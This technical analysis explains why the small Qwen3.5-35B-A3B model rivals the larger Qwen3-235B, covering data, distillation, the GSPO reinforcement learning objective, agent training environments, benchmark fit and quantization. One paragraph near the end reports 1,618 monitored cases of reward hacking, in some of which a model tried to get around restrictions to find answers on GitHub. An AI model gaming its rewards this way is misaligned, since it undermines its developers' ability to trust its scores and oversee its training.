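The three larger new models improved more than their size explains, and the two smallest improved less. Perhaps the larger vocabulary, the images and the 82 additional languages take up too much of a very small model's capacity.

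The gain also depends on the kind of text. Comparing the 35B model with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate fell from 8.76 to 7.92 on Markdown files, which are mostly software documentation, and from 7.04 to 6.52 on computer science papers. On fiction and news it fell by less than 0.1. This uneven pattern looks more like a change in data than in architecture, since a better layout should help with most kinds of text, and it fits Alibaba's account of adding scientific material. A later cut-off date for the training data might also help with documentation and computer science, where the subject matter changes quickly. But encyclopedia articles in languages other than English improved by only 0.08, which is surprisingly little after such a large expansion in languages. (The test may contain few of the added ones.)

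Tan and colleagues did not test the 235B model. If its base version followed their curve, it would score about 0.53 points better than Qwen3-30B-A3B, or around 6.0, and the 35B model's gain of 0.28 would be roughly half that difference. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they tested has 36 billion parameters. The test still seems to measure something useful, since a lower compression rate on technical text correlated strongly with higher accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, across the 80 models (a rank correlation of −0.88).

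### Base-model scores for the 35B and 235B models

Alibaba's launch post compares the base version of the 235B model only with the 397B flagship and other companies' models. Base scores for the 35B model come from *No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training of a new model at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI. Eight tests appear in both sources.

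| Test | Subject | 235B base (tested by Alibaba) | 35B base (tested by Cai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 42.8 | 47.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| EvalPlus | Python programming | 77.6 | 83.1 |
| MultiPL-E | Programming in several languages | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 87.4 | 86.1 |
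| BBH | Reasoning | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 91.2 | 87.7 |
| **Average** | | **71.0** | **72.5** |

Each model leads on four tests and the averages are close, so it seems plausible that the 35B model had already more or less caught up on this kind of test before post-training. But each tester used its own prompts and scoring, and base models are very sensitive to both. Cai and colleagues gave no worked examples on most tests, so a model could lose points for answering in the wrong format. In their tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B's base version scored 45.2 on MMLU-Pro, 21.9 points below the 35B model's base version. After they fine-tuned both models on the same examples, the gap shrank to 4.7 points.

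Alibaba's own base-model table avoids the problem of different testers, but it doesn't include the 35B model. The flagship's base version beats the 235B model's by an average of 5.1 points over 18 tests, leading by 15.1 points on SuperGPQA and 13.5 on MultiPL-E and tying on C-Eval, the Chinese exam. Extra size is unlikely to explain the SuperGPQA gain, because Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from another Chinese company, scores 44.9 in the same table, only two points above the 235B model. The gain must come mostly from data, architecture or training methods, all of which carried over to the 35B model to some degree.

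### New data in the old architecture

A clean test of data quality would be to train one architecture twice, changing only the data. Cai and colleagues came fairly close. Their model, 801-30B-A3B, has the same architecture as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they trained it from scratch on 11.8 trillion tokens of their own data, a third as many as Alibaba used. They then fine-tuned several base models on the same 6.3 billion tokens of examples, without reinforcement learning.

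| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 801-30B-A3B | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Old | Old | New |
| Pretraining tokens (trillions) | 36 | 11.8 | Undisclosed |
| Base version, average of 13 tests | 66.2 | 73.1 | 76.7 |
| After the same fine-tuning, average of 13 general tests | 78.3 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified, after fine-tuning | 9.1 | 34.5 | 12.0 |
| AA-Omniscience (public questions), after fine-tuning | 18.8 | 31.3 | 21.7 |

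(The two sets of 13 tests overlap but are not the same.)

801-30B-A3B, which uses the old architecture, closed 66 percent of the gap between Qwen3-30B-A3B and the 35B model before fine-tuning and 56 percent after it. This agrees with the rough estimate from MMLU-Pro that architecture explains less than half of the improvement. The agreement is only suggestive, because Cai and colleagues' data are not Alibaba's. Their result shows how much new data and methods can achieve without a new architecture, but Alibaba may have reached its score differently.

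Cai and colleagues also changed the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. They used Muon, which is newer than the more common AdamW. In a pilot with the same data mixture and 604 billion training tokens for each optimizer, the model trained with Muon averaged 48.3 on their tests and the one trained with AdamW averaged 45.6. If Alibaba used AdamW for Qwen3, the optimizer could explain a couple of the seven points between the two base models. Cai and colleagues also revised their data and settings together between two pilots and the final run. These revisions raised the average score after one trillion tokens from 47.8 to 52.0 and then to 56.8, but they can't tell how much of that gain came from the data.

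The 35B model's clearest weakness is on SimpleQA Verified, where it scores far below the 235B Thinking model. 801-30B-A3B reached 34.5 percent on this test with 30 billion parameters, so a model doesn't need 235 billion to do well on it. Cai and colleagues removed training passages that shared eight-word sequences with SimpleQA, which would catch direct copies but not reworded ones. 801-30B-A3B's higher score on AA-Omniscience also suggests a broader gain in knowledge. Alibaba's choice of training data may therefore explain much of the 35B model's deficit, and a later model of the same size could probably close a good part of it.

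Data made an even larger difference on software repair. During fine-tuning, Cai and colleagues periodically tested 801-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to existing programs. After 1,922 steps, 801-30B-A3B solved 43.4 percent and Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 8.8 percent. The models have the same architecture, so the difference must come from pretraining. Records of AI agents at work, many of them repairing software, made up 15 percent of the data in 801-30B-A3B's last pretraining stage.

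### How distillation works

Other AI models had written those records. Cai and colleagues ran open-weight models, including DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-OSS, on 220,000 programming tasks and kept 1.1 million successful attempts, totaling more than 100 billion tokens. Training a model on another model's output is a form of distillation, so "better data" and "distillation" can describe the same thing.

In the simplest form, a larger model (the teacher) writes answers and a smaller one (the student) learns to predict them like any other text. A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but a teacher also shows how likely it considered every alternative. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, often measured as

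Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*) / *s*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x*, *s*(*x*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives two possible tokens 90 and 10 percent and the student gives each 50 percent, the difference is 0.53 bits. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher.

The Qwen3 technical report describes strong-to-weak distillation, which the Qwen team used to post-train its smaller models. The smaller model, or student, first learned from answers that larger models had written, with and without thinking. It then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities at each token toward those of a teacher, either the dense Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. This second phase teaches the student to recover from its own mistakes, which rarely appear in a teacher's answers. The team reported that distilling a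 small model gave better results than training it with reinforcement learning, and took about a tenth of the processor time.

### Was the 35B model distilled?

There are good reasons to suspect that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was distilled from a larger model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, its closest counterpart in the previous generation, was trained with strong-to-weak distillation. Alibaba also had a suitable teacher in the 397B flagship, which it released eight days before the 35B model.

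The more recent *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes how the team fine-tuned copies of a Qwen3.5 base model into specialists in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision, using examples and reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training data for a single model that combined their skills. In a later stage, the team trained this model to answer spoken questions the way it answered the same questions in written form. With these methods, a teacher does not have to be larger than its student if it is better at one thing.

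All of this evidence is circumstantial. The launch post doesn't mention distillation, and it describes a reinforcement learning system that "supports Qwen3.5 models of all sizes", so the 35B model may also have had extensive reinforcement learning. Many companies combine the two methods. Distillation at some point in the 35B model's training is likely, but nothing published establishes which teacher Alibaba used or how much of the improvement came from distillation.

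If the 35B model was distilled from a larger one, its scores would still be real, and users would still save memory and computation. The result would show that much of what a large model has learned can be transferred to a small one, but not that the company could have skipped training the large one.

### The cost of training

Training takes more computation per token than running the finished model. Besides the usual two operations per active parameter, it has to work backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The usual estimate of pretraining computation is therefore

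6 × active parameters × tokens.

- 235B model: 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations
- 35B model, if it saw as many tokens: 6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ operations
- 801-30B-A3B: 6 × 3 billion × 11.8 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ operations

The estimate excludes the attention computations that grow with text length, image processing, and post-training. On equal data, training the 35B model would take about a seventh of the computation needed for the 235B model. Alibaba could have doubled the data to 72 trillion tokens and still used only about a quarter of the larger model's computation. Matching that computation would have taken 264 trillion tokens. So the 35B model may well have been trained on far more data than the 235B model, with much less computation.

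Including a teacher's training can change this calculation considerably. If the flagship also saw 36 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding that to the 35B model's own training gives 4.3 × 10²⁴, nearly as much as for the 235B model. For Alibaba, which wanted a flagship anyway and could use it to teach several smaller models, the only extra computation is running the teacher. Writing a trillion tokens of answers would take about 3.4 × 10²² operations, around 5 percent of the student's pretraining. Supplying probabilities for all 36 trillion pretraining tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁴, almost twice the student's pretraining. A company with no large model of its own would have to build one or use someone else's, which open-weight flagships have made much easier.

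## Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Reinforcement learning, the third cause Alibaba credited, fits well with where the 35B model gained most. The model's largest leads over the 235B model are in following instructions and using tools, and programs can generate and grade unlimited practice tasks for both. But reinforcement learning also tends to make models write more before they answer, so some of the gain could come from extra computation on each question.

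### How a model learns from its own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score. Training then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less. The process repeats with thousands of questions. Nobody has to write a perfect answer for the model to copy, but the scoring must be reliable.

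The Qwen team's method from July 2025 is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, credit it with contributing to the improvements in what were then the latest Qwen3 models. In slightly simplified notation, training tries to raise the average, over all questions, of

(1/*G*) Σᵢ min(*s*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*s*ᵢ)*A*ᵢ),

where *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all *r*) / (standard deviation of all *r*)

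and *s*ᵢ = (*P*(*y*ᵢ) / *P*₀(*y*ᵢ))^(1/*n*ᵢ).

*G* is the number of answers to the question, and *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *y*ᵢ, between 0 and 1. The advantage *A*ᵢ measures how far that score is above or below the group's average. *P*₀(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave the whole answer when it wrote it, *P*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability it gives the answer now, and *n*ᵢ is the answer's length in tokens. The ratio *s*ᵢ measures how much training has changed the answer's probability, per token. The clip function replaces any ratio outside a set range with the nearest limit. Zheng and colleagues used a range from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in their experiments.

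Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and gets two right. The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Partway through an update, the numbers might look like this:

| Answer | Score | *A* | *s* | Term in the sum | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 1 | +1 | 1.0002 | 1.0002 | Training keeps raising its probability |
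| 2, right | 1 | +1 | 1.0009 | 1.0004 | Past the limit, so no further push |
| 3, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0.9999 | −0.9999 | Training keeps lowering its probability |
| 4, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0.9992 | −0.9997 | Past the limit, so no further push |

The limits are less tight than they look because they apply per token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.0004 means that the whole answer has become about 49 percent more probable. The limits keep the model from changing too much based on a few attempts.

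If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four had been right or all four wrong, there would have been no difference to learn from. Questions are therefore most useful when the model solves them only some of the time.

### Why mixture-of-experts models were unstable

The ratio *s* is necessary because some answers come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained. Generating answers is slow, so developers usually produce a large batch, split it into parts and update the model after each part.

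An earlier method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), corrects for this separately at every token. That works badly in a mixture-of-experts model, where a small change to the parameters can change which experts the router activates. In Qwen3-30B-A3B's base model, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the experts activated for the same answer changed after a single update. A token's probability can then change sharply for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. Suppose one token's probability halves and another's doubles. GRPO would use ratios of 0.5 and 2, while the probability of the whole answer, which GSPO uses, would not change.

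With GRPO, such noise could build up until the model collapsed, often irreversibly. The team had previously prevented this with Routing Replay, which records the experts chosen for each token and makes the model reuse them during the update. Zheng and colleagues reported in their July paper that GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and scored higher than GRPO with the same amount of computation.

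Later work makes GSPO look less essential. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a version that keeps the clipping but doesn't use the ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlap, so most of GSPO's benefit probably comes from the clipping.

The Qwen team returned to correcting each token in December. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that took hundreds of thousands of processor hours. The team identified a second source of error besides outdated answers. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and may choose different experts. Without a correction for this, training quickly collapsed. When the team reused each batch for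 several updates, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay to keep training stable. They didn't test GSPO in these experiments, so the results don't contradict the July paper, but they show that the team still considered replay useful.

Replay has a drawback too, because it trains the model with experts that it might no longer choose. *PR2* (2026) identifies outdated routes as a key cause of degradation and tries to predict how the router will change.

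Alibaba Cloud's launch post for Qwen3.5 lists "rollout router replay" among its techniques but doesn't name the training objective. The 35B model may therefore have been trained with GSPO, a token-level method or something newer. The choice of objective may matter less than whether training stays stable. In the December experiments, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak scores once training was stable. However, one variant that divided each answer's contribution by its length scored lower even though it trained stably.

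### Training in agent environments

Training an agent requires an environment, not just a question and an answer key. An environment consists of a task, software the agent can act on, and a program that checks the result. The software might be a simulated shop with a customer database, or a copy of a real program with a bug in it.

Alibaba Cloud credits such environments with most of Qwen3.5's post-training gains and supports this with a chart of average rank on five agent benchmarks (BFCL-V4, VITA-Bench, DeepPlanning, Tool-Decathlon and MCP-Mark). The flagship is the only Qwen3.5 model in the post, so the chart presumably doesn't cover the 35B model. An average rank is also hard to interpret because it depends on which other models are compared.

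It is also unclear how many environments Alibaba used. The launch post describes a system that can "accommodate million-scale agent scaffolds and environments", which is a statement about capacity. The model card describes reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments", which could mean a million environments or something else. The promised technical report might settle this, but *What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, still cites it as forthcoming.

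A paper from the same month as Qwen3.5 shows how the Qwen team can make environments in such numbers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, started from 33.3 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept about a million that came with tests and, in most cases, a description of the problem. An AI agent then processed each one in three steps:

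1. It set up the program so that it would run, and wrote a script to check whether the problem was fixed.
2. It ran the script on the program before and after the human programmer's repair. The script had to fail before and pass after.
3. Another AI check rejected scripts that only searched the code for the expected words instead of running it.

If a script failed a check, the agent tried again. This process produced 807,693 environments from almost 53,000 projects, in Python, JavaScript, Go and many other languages. Chen and colleagues removed pull requests that overlapped with known benchmarks. They also acknowledge that some tasks have unclear descriptions or tests that don't match the descriptions.

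They then used the environments for reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software repairs in several programming languages, rose from about 32 percent to a peak of 42. The model's size and architecture stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence of what such training can do for a model close in size to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The gain is large, but the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks. Chen and colleagues also report using the method on Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a larger Alibaba model, but don't mention Qwen3.5.

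Training on fewer environments can work better if they are well chosen. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) repeats an earlier reinforcement learning project on Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but filters the environments for quality and keeps only about 30 percent of them. The gains from training were 106 percent larger than in the earlier project on one test of command-line work and 30 percent larger on another. Alibaba emphasizes its million environments, but a description of how it selected them might be more informative.

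### The April-to-July comparison

Alibaba changed the 235B model's training but not its size between April and July 2025, which makes the two versions a natural experiment on the effect of training. Artificial Analysis tested both, and Dataconomy republished the results. The April model without thinking has an Intelligence Index of 17, according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3 235B A22B (Non-reasoning)*. The July Instruct version, which also answers directly, scores 25 in Dataconomy's *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 Instruct*. The 35B model scores 30.7 with thinking turned off, according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)* (2026).

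The table below also includes the two thinking models. All the scores are from March and April 2026, and the table restores decimal points that Dataconomy dropped.

| Test | 235B April, no thinking | 235B Instruct | 35B model, no thinking | 235B Thinking | 35B model, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 27.2 | 33.3 | 86.3 | 53.2 | 89.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.3 | 75.3 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
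| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.7 | 10.6 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| IFBench | 36.6 | 46.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 72.5 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | – | 31.2 | 55.3 | 67.0 | 62.7 |
| SciCode | 29.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 | 42.4 | 37.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 6.1 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 26.5 |
| **Intelligence Index** | **17** | **25** | **30.7** | **29.5** | **37.1** |
| Output tokens (millions) | 4.1 | 15 | 37 | 63 | 100 |

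The 8-point gain from April to July, with no change in size, is larger than the 5.7-point gain from the July Instruct version to the 35B model without thinking, which is 85 percent smaller. The April model clearly wasn't making full use of its 235 billion parameters, so it is less surprising that a much smaller model could catch up.

Besides changing the reinforcement learning, Alibaba split the model into two versions. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* quotes the company as saying it would train them separately "to achieve the best possible quality".

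The July model also seems to have learned new facts. Qwen reports substantial gains in knowledge of rare facts in the model card for the Instruct version. The model's score on a Chinese test of short factual questions rose from 60.8 to 84.3, and its SimpleQA score rose even more. Rewarding right answers to mathematics problems wouldn't teach a model thousands of obscure facts, so Alibaba very probably added training data.

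The model's context window also grew, from 33,000 tokens in Dataconomy's listing to 262,144. Dataconomy lists no AA-LCR score for the April model, perhaps because the test's documents were too long for it. If Artificial Analysis counted the missing score as zero and weighted its ten tests equally, that zero would account for about 3 of the 8 points.

Finally, the July version wrote 3.7 times as many tokens on the same index. Alibaba calls it a non-thinking model, but it seems to do much more of its reasoning in the answer itself. This would help explain why its largest gains in Alibaba's own tests were in mathematics and logic. Its score rose from 24.7 to 70.3 on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, and from 37.7 to 95.0 on a set of logic puzzles. Tool use improved much less, with a rise from 24.6 to 32.5 on the phone-company tasks in TAU2-Bench.

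The comparison therefore shows that training alone can greatly improve a model of a fixed size, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

### Does the 35B model win by thinking longer?

The 35B model used 100 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, and the 235B Thinking model used 63 million. A critic could say that the smaller model wins only because it thinks for longer. (The 35B model would still need less than a quarter of the computation in total, because each token takes about a seventh as much.)

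With thinking turned off, the 35B model scores 30.7 on the index, slightly more than the 235B Thinking model's 29.5, and uses 41 percent fewer tokens. But this lead depends on a single test, τ²-Bench Telecom, where the 35B model is ahead by 33.1 points. With equal weights, that would add 3.3 points to its index score, more than its whole lead of 1.2. Of the other six component tests in the table, it is ahead only on GPQA, and that 2.9-point lead could easily be chance. Across those six tests, the 235B Thinking model averages 44.7 and the 35B model 39.1.

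The Instruct version is a fairer comparison for the 35B model without thinking, since neither writes a separate chain of reasoning. The 35B model leads on four of the seven tests, with wide margins on τ²-Bench Telecom and AA-LCR. Apart from those two, the models are about level, averaging 35.8 for the 35B model and 36.6 for Instruct across the other five tests. The 35B model still writes more, at 37 million tokens against 15 million for Instruct. The median for open models of the 35B model's size without thinking is 5.3 million.

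The effect of thinking also varies a lot from test to test. It adds 28 points to the 35B model's score on IFBench and 15.9 on Terminal-Bench Hard, but only 2.9 on τ²-Bench Telecom. The 35B model therefore beats the 235B Thinking model at following instructions only with thinking on, but its lead in customer service hardly depends on it.

However, longer reasoning alone can't explain the IFBench result. The 235B Thinking model also reasons at length (Qwen's model card mentions "an increased thinking length"), yet it scores only 5.1 points higher on IFBench than the Instruct version. The 35B model seems to have learned to use its reasoning for this kind of task, perhaps by checking a draft against each requirement. That skill would come from training, even though using it takes extra tokens.

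A rough calculation suggests how much the number of tokens might matter overall. The 35B model scores 30.7 with 37 million tokens and 37.1 with 100 million. If its score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, then at 63 million, the number the 235B Thinking model used, it would score

30.7 + 6.4 × ln(63/37) / ln(100/37) ≈ 34.1.

On this estimate, extra length would account for about 3 points of the 7.6-point lead and leave 4.6 unexplained. But the estimate rests on only two data points, and turning thinking off changes more than the length of the answers. The same slope would also attribute the 235B model's entire 8-point gain from April to July to longer answers, which is hard to believe given everything else that changed. A proper test would compare the two models' scores at several token limits, using the same limits for both. Neither Alibaba nor Artificial Analysis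 has published one.

More tokens don't guarantee a higher score. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) lists an index of only 22.6 for the 4-billion-parameter model without thinking, even though it used 75 million output tokens, twice as many as the 35B model.

### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use what it learned in pretraining.

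They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A base model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60 percent, the trained model is twelve times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the base model could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

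*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews both sides. It cites Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, who found that trained models often do worse than their base models on pass@*k*. Training narrows the range of approaches a model tries, so the model finds the usual solution more reliably but loses some unusual ones. On this view, pretraining limits what a model can solve. Other studies found that pass@*k* rose substantially after training, which suggests that the models had learned to solve problems they could not solve before.

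*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* supports the second view with theory and experiments. It argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at small steps it can already do, which lets it complete long chains of reasoning it could not complete before. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60 percent of the time, it completes all ten in about 0.6 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it completes them in about 60 percent.

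This argument narrows the disagreement. Both sides can accept that the steps come from pretraining, but they differ over whether chaining those steps reliably counts as a new ability. For a long agent task it probably should, since a model that almost never finishes is useless, however good its individual steps are.

The Qwen team's December experiments fit the idea that the base model sets a limit, at least for mathematics. Zheng and colleagues trained three versions of a small experimental Qwen3-Next model, each on example answers from a different AI model, and then trained each version with reinforcement learning. All three ended up at about the same level. If that holds more generally, the source of the example answers matters less than the base model and the length of the reinforcement learning.

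The dispute makes little difference to users, because most people ask a question once and want a right answer. It matters more for explaining the 35B model's scores. If reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, the scores depend on both stages, and it makes little sense to credit each with a separate number of points. In the rough comparison of base scores, the 35B base model was already about level with the 235B one, which also suggests that reinforcement learning started from a strong model.

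### General skill or practice for the test

The strongest reason to suspect that Alibaba's agent training resembled the tests is that its 4B model did about as well as much larger ones on τ²-Bench Telecom, but much worse on the whole index. Without thinking, the 4B model scored 87.7 on τ²-Bench Telecom, the 35B model 86.3 and the 122B model 84.5, the last according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B (Non-reasoning)* (2026). The test has 114 tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance. On the whole index, the same three models scored 22.6, 30.7 and 35.9.

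The 4B model beats the 235B Thinking model by 34.5 points at phone-company support but scores 7 points lower on the overall index. If the customer-service score measured general skill, it should rise with model size, as the index does. It seems more likely to reflect a particular procedure that all the Qwen3.5 models learned. Alibaba could have taught it without training on the test questions, by using simulated service desks with customers, policies and tools. A company that wants to sell customer-service agents has good reason to build such simulations.

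Alibaba's chart of agent progress covers five benchmarks but omits TAU2-Bench, where the 35B model made its largest gain in text. On the three charted benchmarks with scores for both the 35B and 235B models, the 35B model leads by an average of 6.2 points, compared with 22.7 on TAU2-Bench. The near-tie on VITA-Bench fits the claim of general skill least well, because that test, like TAU2-Bench, involves using tools to serve a simulated customer.

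There is also evidence on the other side. In thinking mode, the 35B model solved almost twice as many Terminal-Bench Hard tasks as the 235B Thinking model, and command-line work has little in common with a phone company's help desk. Artificial Analysis also rated the 397B flagship at 1,221 and the 235B model at 860 on GDPval-AA, which compares models on office work such as preparing presentations. With that gap, graders should prefer the flagship's work about eight times out of nine. But the flagship is much larger than the 35B model, so the smaller model may not have the same office skills.

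Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the May 2026 launch post for a later flagship model, defends the claim of general skill. It states that none of the environments in its agent benchmarks appeared in training. It also says that gains on any subset of the benchmarks reliably predict gains on the rest, which Alibaba takes as a sign of real generalization.

This evidence is relevant but has two problems. An environment can be new while the type of task is familiar, as when an experienced travel agent uses a different airline's booking system. And if Alibaba expanded every kind of training environment at once, scores on all benchmarks would rise together even if practice in one area did nothing for the others. To separate the two explanations, Alibaba would have to leave out a whole category of environments, such as customer service, and see whether the model still improved at those tasks.

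The same post also reports that during reinforcement learning on software tasks, Alibaba's monitoring flagged 1,618 cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In some cases, the model had tried to get around restrictions and find the correct answers on GitHub. If a company doesn't catch such cases, it will train its model to cheat, and the model will still score highly in training.

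The 35B model's leads on BFCL-V4 and Terminal-Bench Hard suggest that it is moderately better than the 235B model at using tools in general. Its much larger lead on TAU2-Bench more likely reflects skill at one kind of job, so a business with a different kind of job should test both models on its own tasks.

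## Memory, speed and price in use

If the 35B model is roughly as good as the 235B model, the practical case for it depends on how much less memory, time and money it takes to run. It has about a seventh of the parameters, both total and active. Its memory use is lower by nearly the same ratio. When one person uses the machine, its gain in writing speed is about half that ratio, and on some price lists it is hardly cheaper.

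### Memory for the weights

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

| Bits per parameter | 35B model | 235B model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70 GB | 470 GB |
| 8 | 35 GB | 235 GB |
| 4 | 18 GB | 118 GB |

Real 4-bit files are slightly larger than 4 bits per parameter would imply, partly because a common 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, lists its 4-bit versions of the 35B model at 18.5 to 19.2 GB in *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks*.

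The running model also needs memory for its key-value cache. Hardware Corner, a website that tests computers for running AI models, measured 19 GB in total for the 4-bit 35B model with 4,000 tokens of text, 22 GB with 131,000 and 25 GB with 262,000. A graphics card with 24 GB can therefore handle all but the longest texts. The 235B model used 124.9 GB, apparently also at about 4 bits, in oMLX's *community--Qwen3-235B-A22B*, a user's speed test on an Apple computer. That much memory requires several graphics cards or a computer with unusually large shared memory.

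All the experts have to stay loaded in memory because the router selects the ones for each token only just before they are used. If it selected them at random, an answer of 100 tokens would use about 96 percent of the experts in each layer. Real routers select some experts more often than others, so the true share is probably lower, but not low enough to leave most experts out.

A computer can keep some of the weights in slower memory and fetch them as needed, but this makes the model much slower. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran two larger Qwen3.5 models with 57 and 91 percent of their weights outside the processor's fast memory. The models reached only 4 to 22 percent of the throughput expected from models that fit entirely in fast memory. The slowdown is smaller when only a little has to be kept in slower memory. Hardware Corner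 used this method to run the 35B model with a 262,000-token context limit on a 24 GB card. With 38,000 tokens of text in the context, the model generated 56 tokens per second, compared with about 100 when everything fit on the card.

### What compression costs in quality

Software compresses a model to 4 bits by rounding each parameter to one of 16 values and storing a scale for each small group of parameters. The rounding errors change the model's predictions. Unsloth measured the change for the 35B model by perplexity and by the average divergence between the original model's probabilities and the compressed copy's.

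| Unsloth version | File size | Perplexity | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 36.0 GB | 6.54 | 0.003 |
| 5 bits | 23.2 GB | 6.55 | 0.007 |
| 4 bits | 19.2 GB | 6.59 | 0.014 |
| 3 bits | 16.1 GB | 6.72 | 0.031 |
| 2 bits | 12.0 GB | 7.04 | 0.097 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 raises perplexity by less than 1 percent, while going to 2 bits raises it by almost 8 percent. Quality holds up fairly well when the experts are compressed, even to 3 bits, but not when the attention layers or the output of the Gated DeltaNet layers are. The experts hold more than nine-tenths of the parameters, so keeping the sensitive parts at higher precision takes little extra space.

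Unsloth warns that both measures can mislead, citing a test of another company's model in which a 2-bit file did better on coding and knowledge questions than a larger 3-bit file, despite having worse divergence. Marie (2026), in *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*, therefore tested compressed Qwen3.5 models, including the 35B model, on 750 to 998 questions in science, coding, mathematics and general knowledge. He measured the relative increase in errors, so a fall from 90 to 85 percent correct counts as 50 percent more errors, and he treated changes of up to about 10 percent as noise. He found 4 bits very safe overall and 3 bits not always good enough, and advised against 2 bits for every Qwen3.5 model he tested except the flagship. The damage at 2 bits hardly showed on easy mathematics questions but did show on knowledge questions, which matters for the 35B model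 because factual recall is already its weak point.

The evidence on longer tasks is poorer. Schwartz (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, ran the 35B model on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 36.2 percent at 16 bits, 40.4 percent at 8 and 38.8 percent at 5. The 16-bit version ran out of time on 275 tasks and the compressed versions on 11 and 8, so the comparison mostly measures speed rather than ability. Schwartz's best result, 46.0 percent, came from running the original weights in different software. This is still far below the 69.2 percent in Alibaba's table, and he could not find a detailed description of how Alibaba ran the test. The set-up evidently matters much more here than the difference between 5 and 8 bits.

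Companies with larger machines can use 8 bits with almost no loss in scores. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit configurations and found a median score change of −0.15 points, while energy use fell by about 27 percent.

### Speed for one user

To write one token, the processor has to read every active parameter from memory. With a single user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which sets a ceiling on speed:

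tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter).

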